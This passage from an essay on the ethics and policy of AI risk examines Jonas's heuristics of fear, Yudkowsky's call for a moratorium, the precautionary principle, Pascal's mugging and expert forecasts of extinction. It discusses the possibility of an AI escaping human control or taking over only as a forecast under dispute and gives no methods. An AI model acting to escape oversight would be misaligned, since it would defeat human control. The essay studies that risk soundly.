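The most serious political charge against Jonas is that his appeal to fear leads to dictatorship. He doubted that people in rich countries would willingly give up their comforts for future generations. He wondered whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might do better than a liberal democracy, and whether rulers might have to use a version of Plato's noble lie, a myth told to citizens for the good of the city. The historian Richard Wolin accused him of flirting with an educational dictatorship. According to Dinneen, the political theorist Kerry Whiteside traced the problem to Jonas's reliance on science,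 arguing that his reasoning leads to authoritarian government because most people find the science hard to follow and don't want to change their habits.

Dinneen replies that Jonas was applying his own method, presenting tyranny as another catastrophe to imagine in the hope that people would restrain themselves while they still had a choice. Franzini Tibaldeo agrees that Jonas meant the remarks as a provocation, and says that he mentioned ecological tyranny only as something to avoid. The book offers some support for this, since Jonas hopes in it that the grim truth might inspire many people and make the lie unnecessary.

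Jonas's later comments count against this reading. In a passage from his memoirs that Ferguson quotes, Jonas discusses these accusations and insists that some limits on freedom will be essential for survival. He also suggests that democracy and individualism aren't the forms of government and life best suited to the future. He doesn't say that he had only been warning about tyranny, though he easily could have. Dinneen and Franzini Tibaldeo have found a more attractive version of the argument, but probably not the one Jonas believed.

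Coronel Tarancón, by contrast, openly defends strong government. He thinks the choice between ecological disaster and tyranny is a false dilemma. In his view, disaster is guaranteed if we carry on as we are, but only probable under a state with great powers. Citizens' assemblies, selection by lot and rotation of office could also keep such a state in check. He would allow governments to act only on fears that the international scientific community supports. He compares this to a patient with gangrene who agrees to lose a foot because a doctor says the whole leg will otherwise have to be amputated. If the doctor is wrong, the patient loses the foot unnecessarily.

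This defence is more convincing for climate change than for AI. Climate scientists broadly agree about the danger, so the public has good reason to trust their warnings. Experts on AI disagree about how likely a takeover is, so fear of one would not yet justify exceptional powers under Coronel Tarancón's own rule. It would probably not meet Wolin's standard either, which required compelling evidence of an approaching catastrophe before anyone even considers emergency measures. But an elected parliament can pass an ordinary law requiring safety tests because its voters are worried without acting tyrannically.

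### Jonas and the case for halting AI

*Entre a destruição e a redenção* (Henriques, 2025) uses Jonas to defend one of the most drastic proposals about AI, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky didn't sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought six months was far too short. He wrote in *Time* that a superhuman AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, leaving no researchers to learn from the mistake.

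He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium. Governments would shut down the large computing clusters that train the most powerful systems, limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and track every specialized chip sold. They would sign treaties to stop the work from moving elsewhere and, as a last resort, destroy illegal data centres with air strikes.

Henriques objects to calling people like Yudkowsky technophobes. He instead contrasts a critical attitude, which seeks to limit technology, with a dogmatic one, which accepts its unlimited growth as inevitable. He argues that Jonas gives the cautious side the stronger case, and concludes that we should hold back new technologies until we have enough data to rule out the bad prognoses, though he admits this is utopian. He also cites a 2022 survey of AI experts, whose median answer was a 10 percent chance that human failure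 to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

If the true figure is near 10 percent, Jonas's axiom seems to apply, since developers would be gambling with humanity as a whole. But the condition for ending the halt is very hard to meet, because no amount of data could completely rule out a bad outcome from a machine nobody has built. A temporary restraint might therefore become permanent.

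The air strikes are harder to defend, because one country would be attacking another on the basis of a disputed forecast. They might also start a nuclear war, which is itself a very bad prognosis. Yudkowsky thinks AI is the greater risk, but that is a judgement about probability, and it doesn't follow from the rule that the bad prognosis comes first.

Someone could also accept Jonas's argument and reject the moratorium. Franzini Tibaldeo quotes Jonas as saying that the "headlong race of progress" was over but guarded progress was not. A follower of Jonas could support strict testing and slower releases as a form of guarded progress.

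### Imagining the people whom AI harms now

Jonas was concerned with future people because we have no connection with them, not even living at the same time. He seems to have assumed that we respond more readily to the living. But Alder's directors may live in the same city as the women their program rejected and still feel nothing for them. The directors have never met these women, and the program scored them so low that nobody at the firm read their applications. If we have a duty to imagine future victims because they are absent, we should have a similar duty to imagine these women.

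Some people who fear future AI may find present victims harder to imagine than future ones. A director who has seen a dozen films about rebellious machines can easily picture a takeover, but sees a woman who never got an interview only as a low score in a file. Jonas ended his book with Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault you are more prone to. For Alder, that would mean reading some of the rejected applications before another forecast.

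Aristotle also observed that wealth, strength and plenty of friends tend to make people fearless. Someone whom hiring programs are unlikely to reject has little reason to fear them, and may need to try harder to imagine how they affect others. Mitchell made a similar complaint about Hinton's privilege.

Fear wouldn't always be the right response. It makes sense to fear for women who have yet to apply, but pity or indignation suits those whom the program has already rejected. This changes Jonas's view only slightly because, as Ferguson notes, he once described fear for future generations as a kind of anticipatory pity.

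The priority of the bad prognosis is harder to apply to present harm. A biased hiring program can wrong thousands of women without threatening the existence or essence of humanity. One could argue that people whom machines treat unjustly aren't living the "genuine" human life that Jonas wanted to preserve. But the rule would then cover almost every serious injustice and couldn't help us choose between them. Jonas's argument therefore gives us a reason to pay attention to the victims of bias, but not to put them first.

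Coronel Tarancón insists that fear of ecological catastrophe must not become an excuse for ignoring deep inequalities between countries and classes, and wants governments to tackle extreme poverty and extreme wealth together. The demand is reasonable, but it rests more on a commitment to equality than on the heuristics of fear. Alder's chair could spend an afternoon with the rejected applications without settling that question first, and she might then have Birch's reason for repairing the program as well as her own.

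## When does a possible catastrophe justify action before there is proof?

Jonas's rule of acting on the worse forecast doesn't specify how likely that forecast has to be. Governments face the same question whenever they regulate a new chemical or crop. Many have turned to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, cautions against equating this principle with Jonas's idea. Jonas proposed an absolute moral duty, whereas governments are supposed to adjust precautionary measures as scientists learn more.

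### Weak and strong forms

Supporters of the precautionary principle often point to asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that regulators disregarded early warnings because there was no proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and that by the time there was proof, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

The 1992 Rio Declaration contains the best-known weak form of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They may still reject a measure that they decide costs too much.

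In 1998 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists at a meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, drew up a stronger form of the precautionary principle. They wanted precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and they wanted the activity's proponent, "rather than the public", to "bear the burden of proof". The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) is stricter still, stating that activities "should not proceed" where people don't fully understand the possible harm.

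The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who collected these texts and many others, calls the weak form a truism, though a useful one, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). It is a good answer to the nearly one-fifth of Americans in one poll who agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure there was a problem.

Applied to AI, the weak form lets a parliament require safety tests before anyone has proved that a machine could escape human control. The strictest form would forbid a laboratory from training a more powerful system until it had shown that the system posed no appreciable risk. Henriques's proposal to hold back new technologies until we can rule out the bad prognoses is an example of the strictest form.

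### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein criticizes a strong form of the precautionary principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Critics usually object that a country that followed this rule would bankrupt itself. Sunstein thinks a worse problem is that the rule forbids every option, including doing nothing.

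Regulation can kill people by depriving them of benefits. If a government requires years of testing before approving a drug, it protects patients from bad drugs, but some may die waiting for a good one. Regulation can also replace one risk with another. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. When the United States considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of its Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close some local water systems and leave people drinking from private wells that contained even more arsenic. In each case, the strong form of the precautionary principle would rule out both the danger and the regulation meant to reduce it.

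A ban on advanced AI might delay a cure that such a system would have found, and if only one country adopts it, the work might move to another with laxer rules. Nobody can show that either risk is zero, so a rule that prohibits any action not proven safe would also prohibit the ban.

Sunstein thinks the strong form of the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance only because people look at one danger at a time. Someone thinking about a runaway machine doesn't notice the patients waiting for a cure, and the reverse can also happen.

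Steel (2014), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the defense of precaution that says causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so the harm a technology does should count for more than the benefits lost by banning it. A government that passes a regulation also acts, so it causes whatever harm the regulation causes. If causing harm is worse, that counts against the regulator as much as the developer.

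### Choosing the option with the best worst case

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the precautionary principle by limiting it to cases where extreme caution makes sense. He started from a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin is a poor rule for everyday use. Suppose one option will bring you either 7 or 6, and another either 15 or 5. If you follow maximin, you choose the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, and you give up the chance of 15 to avoid losing a single unit. You would have to do this even if you were 99 percent sure of getting the 15.

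Gardiner borrowed from John Rawls, the political philosopher, a set of conditions under which the rule is more plausible. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports them, there are four:

- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
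- The feared outcomes are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. He thinks people who argue about climate change mostly agree on the rule but disagree about whether its conditions are met. The same may be true of the debate about advanced AI.

Gardiner's rule applies only when the odds are unknown. This condition seems to hold for an AI catastrophe, because estimates of its chance differ by a factor of 100 or more. Critics who call all such estimates worthless end up strengthening the case for attending to the worst outcome, since that case is better the less anyone knows about the odds. People who confidently put the risk at 10 percent can't use the rule, because they claim to know the odds.

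They could still give bad outcomes extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown odds. Risk-avoidance means paying more attention to worse scenarios even when the odds are known. Most people are risk-avoiding. Sunstein notes that they would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's average loss is $19.80.

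The hardest condition to satisfy is that people care little about gains above an acceptable minimum. If advanced AI would find a treatment for a disease that kills a million people a year, a ten-year halt would lead to ten million more deaths. A healthy person with a good job may regard the world without advanced AI as an acceptable minimum, but someone dying of that disease would not. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Extinction may be one of them. But the patients' deaths are losses too, and it is odd to describe preventing them as a gain that nobody much cares about.

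Whether the condition holds depends largely on the measure. Three months of safety tests before a release would mean giving up very little, so the condition could hold for the tests but not for an indefinite halt.

**Unacceptable outcomes.** Continued development meets this condition if it could lead to extinction. But the cautious option also has to guarantee something better, and a halt might not, because a government or company could go on training systems in secret. The worst outcome of a halt would then also be extinction, and maximin would give us no reason to choose a halt.

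An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows how strange the results of maximin can be. A lake is dying, and scientists disagree about whether to add iron acetate. One group thinks it will save the lake, another thinks the lake will recover anyway, and a third thinks the lake will die either way. The chemical will also harm animals that drink the water. Suppose the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. The worst outcome of treating the lake is −17, because the lake may still die and the animals will be harmed. The worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so following maximin means leaving the lake untreated.

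Under a rival rule, minimax regret, you choose the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Treating the lake unnecessarily falls short by 5, and leaving it alone when treatment would have saved it falls short by 7, so under this rule you would treat it. Some writers prefer minimax regret as a version of precaution because it counts forgone benefits, while Hansson defends maximin. The two rules can disagree about any AI safeguard that, like the iron acetate, might fail.

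Häggström argues that an AI takeover is a realistic danger, which critics who call it science fiction deny. The philosopher David Resnik suggests that a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as that it fits with what we know or resembles past cases. He adds that a plausible threat may still be extremely improbable. A critic could therefore accept that a takeover is plausible in this sense without being very worried about it. Evidence about what existing systems do could change either side's mind.

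If a takeover is realistic, Gardiner's conditions together support safeguards against it that are reliable and require little sacrifice, but they don't support a long halt. Steel complains that the conditions make almost any decision easy, because hardly anyone would refuse to give up very little to prevent a catastrophe for certain. Gardiner hoped to start from easy cases and move on to harder ones, but other rules give the same answers in the easy cases, so those cases don't show which rule to follow in hard ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that his rule captures our intuitions even about the standard environmental examples.

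### Matching the precaution to the threat

Steel's own version keeps the weak form as a limit on how governments make decisions, so they can't use uncertainty as a reason for inaction. It also requires them to specify what harm they want to prevent, how much evidence should trigger action, and what they will do. He calls the requirement that these three fit together proportionality, and divides it into consistency and efficiency.

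Consistency means that a rule must not forbid the precaution it recommends. The rule "If an activity could possibly lead to human extinction, ban it" fails this test when applied to AI. It would require a ban on AI, but it would also forbid that ban, because the ban could possibly lead to extinction if we one day needed advanced AI to stop an engineered plague.

Steel's remedy is to choose a safety target and then require just enough evidence that the precautionary principle doesn't forbid the same precautions it recommends. For example, the principle might apply only where there is a credible scientific argument that an activity could cause extinction. It could then probably recommend compulsory safety tests, since nobody has a comparable argument that the tests could kill everyone. It probably couldn't recommend the air strikes on illegal data centres that Yudkowsky proposes, because they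 could start a nuclear war. Steel similarly argues that the principle can't justify a pre-emptive war such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq if no version of the principle can consistently recommend it.

Efficiency means preferring the least burdensome precaution that passes the consistency test. If licensing and a complete halt would both meet the safety target, a government should choose licensing.

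This is a better answer to Sunstein than Gardiner's, because it applies even when precautions have serious drawbacks. But it can still allow too much. If extinction is the only harm the rule counts, a halt that delays a cure and leads to ten million deaths is still consistent with it. And if no measure with fewer drawbacks would meet the target, the efficiency requirement doesn't rule out a halt either.

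Steel accepts that governments may trade some catastrophic risk for ordinary benefits. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out that anyone who allows such trades seems to need either a rule for ignoring small differences in catastrophic risk or a threshold below which the risk doesn't count. Either way, someone has to judge how large the risk is.

### Act now or wait a year?

Suppose a danger has a 5 percent chance of being real. If it is real and nobody averts it, we will lose 10,000 units of whatever we value. A measure that uses up 10 of those units has a 1 in 10 chance of averting the danger if it is real.

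On average, the measure saves 0.05 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 50 units, so the expected net gain is 40 after subtracting its cost of 10. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the expected net gain is 1,000*p* − 10, which is positive whenever *p* is above 1 percent. The measure is worth taking even though the danger is probably not real and the measure would probably fail if it were. Under maximin, we would reject it, because the worst possible loss is 10,010 with the measure and 10,000 without it.

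Perhaps we should wait. Suppose a year of research would show for certain whether the danger is real. There is a 95 percent chance that we would learn it isn't, and then we would save the 10 units. But by then the measure might no longer be possible. Hospitals and banks might depend on the system, for example, and be unable to switch it off. Let *q* be the chance that the measure is still as effective as it is today. We would buy it only if the danger proved real, so the expected gain from waiting is

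0.05 × (1,000*q* − 10) = 50*q* − 0.5.

Waiting is worth more than acting now, which is worth 40, only if *q*, the chance of keeping the option, is above 0.81. If we were certain to keep the option, waiting would be worth 49.5 and we should wait. If there were a 1 in 4 chance of losing it, waiting would be worth 37 and we should act now.

The calculation overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that the catastrophe can't happen during the year and that the research will settle the question. Research on AI is more likely to change people's estimates a little, and if we learned nothing during the year, waiting would only put the measure at risk.

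The calculation also makes favorable assumptions about the measure. The cost of 10 has to include any benefits we forgo. If the measure were a halt that cost 200 units in delayed medicines and other goods, we would expect to lose 150 units by adopting it, and it would be worthwhile only if the danger were more than 20 percent likely. The measure could also create new risks. It lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, from 5 percent to 4.5. If it also drove research to a more reckless developer and so raised the chance by 0.4 points, the remaining benefit would only equal the original cost of 10.

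### Pascal's mugging

In the example, a measure against a 5 percent danger saves 50 units on average. It would save the same amount against a one-in-a-billion danger if the possible loss were 500 billion units. Anyone free to invent the size of the loss can therefore use this calculation to justify acting.

Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a much larger reward tomorrow. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. The mugger raises the offer until the reward, multiplied by the tiny probability Pascal gives to his telling the truth, is worth more than the wallet, and Pascal hands it over.

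Most people think Pascal has made a mistake, but the mistake is hard to identify. One suggestion is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But small risks add up. A chemical plant might have 20,000 valves, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal leak. An engineer who applied Buffon's threshold to each valve would ignore them all, although the chance of at least one fatal leak is about 63 percent.

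Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), give another reason why the problem is difficult. Imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. Someone offers to exchange it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, which seems a good trade. They then offer a slightly smaller chance of a hundred years, and continue making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 such trades, you have less than one chance in a billion trillion of an unimaginably long life, and will almost certainly die today. To avoid this, you must either refuse a trade that offers ten times as many years for almost the same risk, or deny that a series of improvements leaves you better off. All of these options, including accepting the final gamble, are uncomfortable, so philosophers still disagree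 about whether tiny chances of vast gains or losses should decide what we do.

Some arguments about AI do resemble the mugging. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) complain that some people count every human life that might ever follow as part of the loss. Extinction then looks so bad that almost any chance of it outweighs everything else. Coronel Tarancón's version of Jonas's bet, with its infinite loss, is open to the same objection. A calculation with infinite losses also can't show that reducing the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent does any good, because 1 percent of an infinite loss is as large as 10 percent of it.

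The Pascal objection doesn't apply to people who put the risk at several percent, because it concerns vast losses with tiny probabilities. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 5 percent chance that all of them will die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely. If the 5 percent is wrong, the error is in the forecast rather than in giving too much weight to a tiny probability.

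A more careful critic might say that the relevant number is the chance that an action will make a difference. A government's safety law could perhaps reduce the risk by half a percentage point, as in the example, but one person's donation might reduce it by one part in a billion. This is a fair point about donations, but many useful things are made up of small contributions, and a single vote for a safety law has only a tiny chance of deciding an election. If the law as a whole is worth having, the small effect of each person's support doesn't make that support a case of Pascal's mugging.

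### How likely do forecasters think a catastrophe is?

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people trained and skilled in general forecasting) spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind. The table shows the participants' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The last column shows the expected net gain from the measure in the example if each estimate were correct.

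| Group and estimate | Chance of extinction | Net gain from acting now |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | −6.2 |
| Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 1% | 0 |
| AI experts, 25th percentile | 0.25% | −7.5 |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 20 |
| AI experts, 75th percentile | 12% | 110 |

The lowest quarter of superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read on the institute's graph. Whether the measure is worthwhile therefore depends on which expert one trusts. The organizers reported that few people changed their minds during months of argument.

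Other estimates vary just as much. The 10 percent median from the 2022 survey that Henriques cites also covers permanent loss of power, so it isn't directly comparable. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest on the future of AI, Bates calculated a risk of about 1.6 percent that an out-of-control system would cause a catastrophe. The contest used a range of 7 to 35 percent. Bates warned that averages mislead when the inputs may be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and preferred to say the risk was probably below 3 percent. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave 15 percent and called herself an optimist.

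The tournament and the survey both predate GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to what forecasters believe now. They do show how much informed people could disagree about the same question.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of these estimates. They say that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for their evidence, and that a forecast of extinction needs evidence too.

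An insurer can use past accidents to predict new ones, but a forecaster has no past event much like losing control of a superintelligent machine. People have compared such a loss of control to the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from either comparison whether anyone can build or control such a machine.

A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases when estimating a risk. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that wiped out a civilization, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones should be. Physicists can estimate how much dust would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests. We have no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop, so forecasts about AI rely on the forecaster's judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as a feeling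 dressed up as a number.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is almost no evidence of how well she predicts very rare events. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of everything. One reports it exactly. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a probability ten thousand times too high. Their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point, so luck hides the difference in their scores. With a logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, you would need roughly 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead. With the Brier score, which uses the squared error, you would need about a trillion.

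This is because, if the second forecaster's floor is ε (here 0.01), the gap between their average scores is on the order of ε² for the logarithmic score and ε³ for the Brier score. The random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting the gap takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts with the logarithmic score or 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also gives forecasters an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, but only a tiny one for assigning 1 percent to something that doesn't.

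Their last argument is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government forbids a company to release a model openly, the company is entitled to an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of a 10 percent risk is not enough.

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, which treats a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something and so allows people to assign one to an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, but they doubt that anyone has enough evidence for such a belief to justify coercing others.

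Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, makes a more practical defence in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities are useful for policy even when events are rare or unique. One reason is that they let us track who predicts AI progress well, and so hold forecasters to account. This works for predictions about what a system will be able to do next year, which Narayanan and Kapoor also consider worthwhile, but not for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to check them.

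A better reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to use numbers. If it rejects the measure in the example as too expensive, it is acting as though the danger were less than 1 percent likely. It only has to decide whether the risk is above or below 1 percent, which is easier than choosing between 3 and 4 percent. But the tournament's estimates fall on both sides of 1 percent, so even this question has no agreed answer.

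One reader commented below the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, while the Wingspread group put it on whoever wants to do something dangerous. The evidence about AI can't settle who should carry that burden, because the disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is poor.

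Another reader pointed out that the assumptions behind an estimate are often unclear. The 5 percent in the example is the risk if nobody adopts the measure, but an estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 may already account for many precautions that companies and governments are expected to take. A low estimate of that kind wouldn't show that the precautions are unnecessary, just as a low rate of deaths from fire doesn't show that a city can close its fire stations.

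Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The example partly supports them. If the measure cost 1 unit instead of 10, it would be worth adopting at any probability above 0.1 percent, and every estimate in the table is higher than that. People who accept the superforecasters' median or the experts' could all support it. They would still disagree about the measure at a cost of 10, and they would all reject a halt that cost 200.

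## What separates a speculative risk from an observed one?

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the danger of machines that nobody had built. Some critics think ethicists should not consider such machines until there is good reason to believe they are coming. One of the best statements of this complaint predates the current dispute over AI and is about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules.

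### "If and then"

In *If and Then* (2007), Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, criticized how philosophers were debating technologies that might one day make people immortal or connect their minds to machines. In Nordmann's view, their typical sentence starts with an "if" about a technology that might be possible and goes on to a "then" about a consequence that needs attention now, and by the end everyone has forgotten that the technology was only a possibility.

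Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. He accepts that if we could ever stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was as bad as murder. But some enthusiasts already treat anyone who doubts the research as complicit in murder. They take a merely possible treatment for granted and use it to demand support for the research.

People can take the same shortcut with AI. "A superintelligent machine with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so we must stop it" leaves out whether anyone can build such a machine and whether it would have the wrong goals.

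Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who direct it at incredible futures neglect the technologies already changing the world. He thinks we have no standpoint from which to judge a future in which technology has remade human beings, because a fixed human nature may not exist and the change would make our present preferences irrelevant. This argument has little force against fear of extinction, since nobody needs a theory of how enhanced people would live to think it would be bad if everyone died.

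He contrasts this with climate change. "If warming continues, the Netherlands will be under water" also begins with "if", but the forecast didn't depend on any scientific breakthrough. People responded by checking whether the trend was real and looking for ways to stop it, rather than by working out the ethics of life under water.

Nordmann accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that anyone who imagines 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could be false, so it is important to consider the possibility that someone will have built it by then. According to Nordmann, this treats two outcomes as equally likely merely because we can't rule either out. That would be a bad inference, but Bostrom only concluded that we should consider the possibility, which doesn't require giving it a probability of one half. In the calculation about acting now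 or waiting a year, for example, the "if" remained as a 5 percent chance that the danger was real. Nordmann's objection works against people who drop the "if", while people who put a number on it avoid the fallacy but still need evidence for the number.

### Lazar's defence of looking ahead

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) accepts much of this criticism. He thinks a lot of writing on existential risk assumes that a technology's internal properties determine its effects on the world. But he wants to keep anticipatory ethics, which means trying to identify and reduce a technology's ethical problems before it is widely used. He borrows the term from Deborah Johnson, who co-wrote the paper on AI anxiety. If a technology can do serious harm before anyone has a remedy, someone has to think about that harm in advance.

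Lazar says that anticipatory ethics is especially appropriate under four conditions:

- The technology is improving rapidly.
- The gap between a research discovery and its use throughout society could be small.
- The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
- People can do something in advance to influence the outcome.

He thinks AI clearly meets the condition about rapid progress. In mid-2022, a program could beat anyone at chess but couldn't cope with a small change to the rules. Less than three years later, general-purpose models could produce almost any kind of content that a talented person could.

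The condition about the gap is more disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that research often takes a long time to become useful products, which would leave more time to wait and see. Lazar replies that companies can send a new AI model to billions of people in a software update. Google's founders took about five years to bring their search algorithm from a university project to hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, Facebook could take a new method for predicting clicks from a research conference to 700 million users within months.

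The range of outcomes is wide even without extinction, since AI might greatly speed up economic growth or make every networked computer insecure. Designers can also intervene by changing how an AI system behaves before they release it, whereas an ethicist who advises a government on whether to allow human cloning can't adjust the clone.

Anticipatory ethics can help only if we can know something about future systems. Lazar therefore limits it to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of possible worlds we can understand reasonably well from what we know about present AI and present society. If we imagine a purely hypothetical machine, almost anything could follow, and we could influence it only by stopping all research. If we also imagine a completely different society, we have even less to go on.

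Within the horizon, Lazar recommends looking for particular hazards and opportunities instead of predicting how everything will turn out. Similarly, a fire inspector can report a locked emergency exit without predicting a fire, and the owner can unlock it right away.

Lazar's example is an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. Agents might stall for years because they are too unreliable, match a competent person at a computer, or far surpass one. He doesn't predict which will happen. But a few large companies already run the platforms where people shop and talk, and agents that act for millions of users could give those companies even more power. Someone designing an agent today can account for this hazard without forecasting the whole economy.

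This answers Nordmann well because the claim remains conditional. A claim about what a certain kind of agent would do under certain conditions is true or false whether or not anyone builds the agent.

### Is transformative AI within the horizon?

Lazar is less sure about what he calls transformative AI, which would rapidly change almost every part of society and have capabilities we can't yet foresee in detail. He compares predicting the results of unlimited scientific progress to predicting what someone would do with infinite wishes from a genie. If transformative AI is beyond the horizon, speculating about it is probably a bad strategy, because better evidence will make the speculation redundant.

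He suspects it is within the horizon, though he says reasonable experts disagree. He sees a real chance that it will arrive within ten years. If it does, it will probably have much the same architecture as today's systems, come from the same companies, and enter a society fairly similar to ours.

The argument is strongest where it concerns society and the companies. People can press today's laboratories to say how a superintelligent system would remain under democratic control, which is one of the projects Lazar recommends. Nordmann would have little reason to object, because he too wanted us to ask why we should accept the promises people are making now.

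The point about architecture is weaker. Lazar says future systems may resemble present ones the way DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 model that can reason through hard mathematics problems, resembles GPT-2, from 2019. But someone who had studied GPT-2 closely in 2019 would have had little idea of what R1 could do. A similar design is a reason to expect that some of today's safety methods will still apply, but it is much weaker evidence of how capable a system will be, which is what people who fear a takeover most need to know.

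The argument also covers only the case in which transformative AI comes soon. If it takes 50 years, both the machines and society may be unrecognizable, but people would also have more time to learn about them, so the limitation isn't serious.

### Did warnings limit algorithmic bias?

Lazar's main evidence that anticipating harm works comes from research on bias, the other side of the dispute. He says discrimination by machine-learning systems has so far done less damage than a reader of that research might have feared. He credits the researchers, who showed that careless use of these systems would produce predictable biases, proposed ways to reduce them, and argued against using systems that nobody could fix.

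If Lazar is right, taking a speculative risk seriously can keep it from becoming an observed one. But a successful warning and a false alarm can look the same afterwards. The researchers may have prevented the harm or exaggerated it. Employers may also have adopted the systems slowly, or feared lawsuits under older discrimination laws. Lazar gives no figures that would help us choose between these explanations.

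The harm may also be larger than it looks. When a program rejects a woman, she rarely learns that a program was involved. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly harmful statements about a group, but that such models still describe different groups in subtly biased ways. The bias that is easiest to measure could therefore fall while the rest remains.

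One could test Lazar's claim by comparing similar employers. Suppose a state requires firms with at least 100 employees to have hiring software tested for bias before they use it. Firms with 95 employees and firms with 105 should otherwise be much alike. If the smaller firms' software kept rejecting qualified women more often than equally qualified men, and the larger firms' software didn't, the tests would probably be the reason. Comparing firms that chose to test with firms that didn't wouldn't be enough, since careful employers might treat women better even without testing.

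Researchers could also run abandoned programs, such as Amazon's recruiting tool, on old applications to estimate how many people the programs would have wrongly rejected. The claim would be weaker if developers who had never heard of the research produced software that was just as fair. It would fail if better records showed that the harm was as great as the researchers had feared.

Even if warnings did limit the harm, many of them were based at least partly on systems already in use. ProPublica examined software that judges were already using, and the 2013 study of search advertisements measured what a real search engine displayed. Lazar partly acknowledges this when he says that researchers intervened in advance "or at least early". His example may show that it is useful to measure a harm while it is still small, which supporters of the harm-focused approach could accept without any interest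 in transformative AI.

### How much evidence should policy require?

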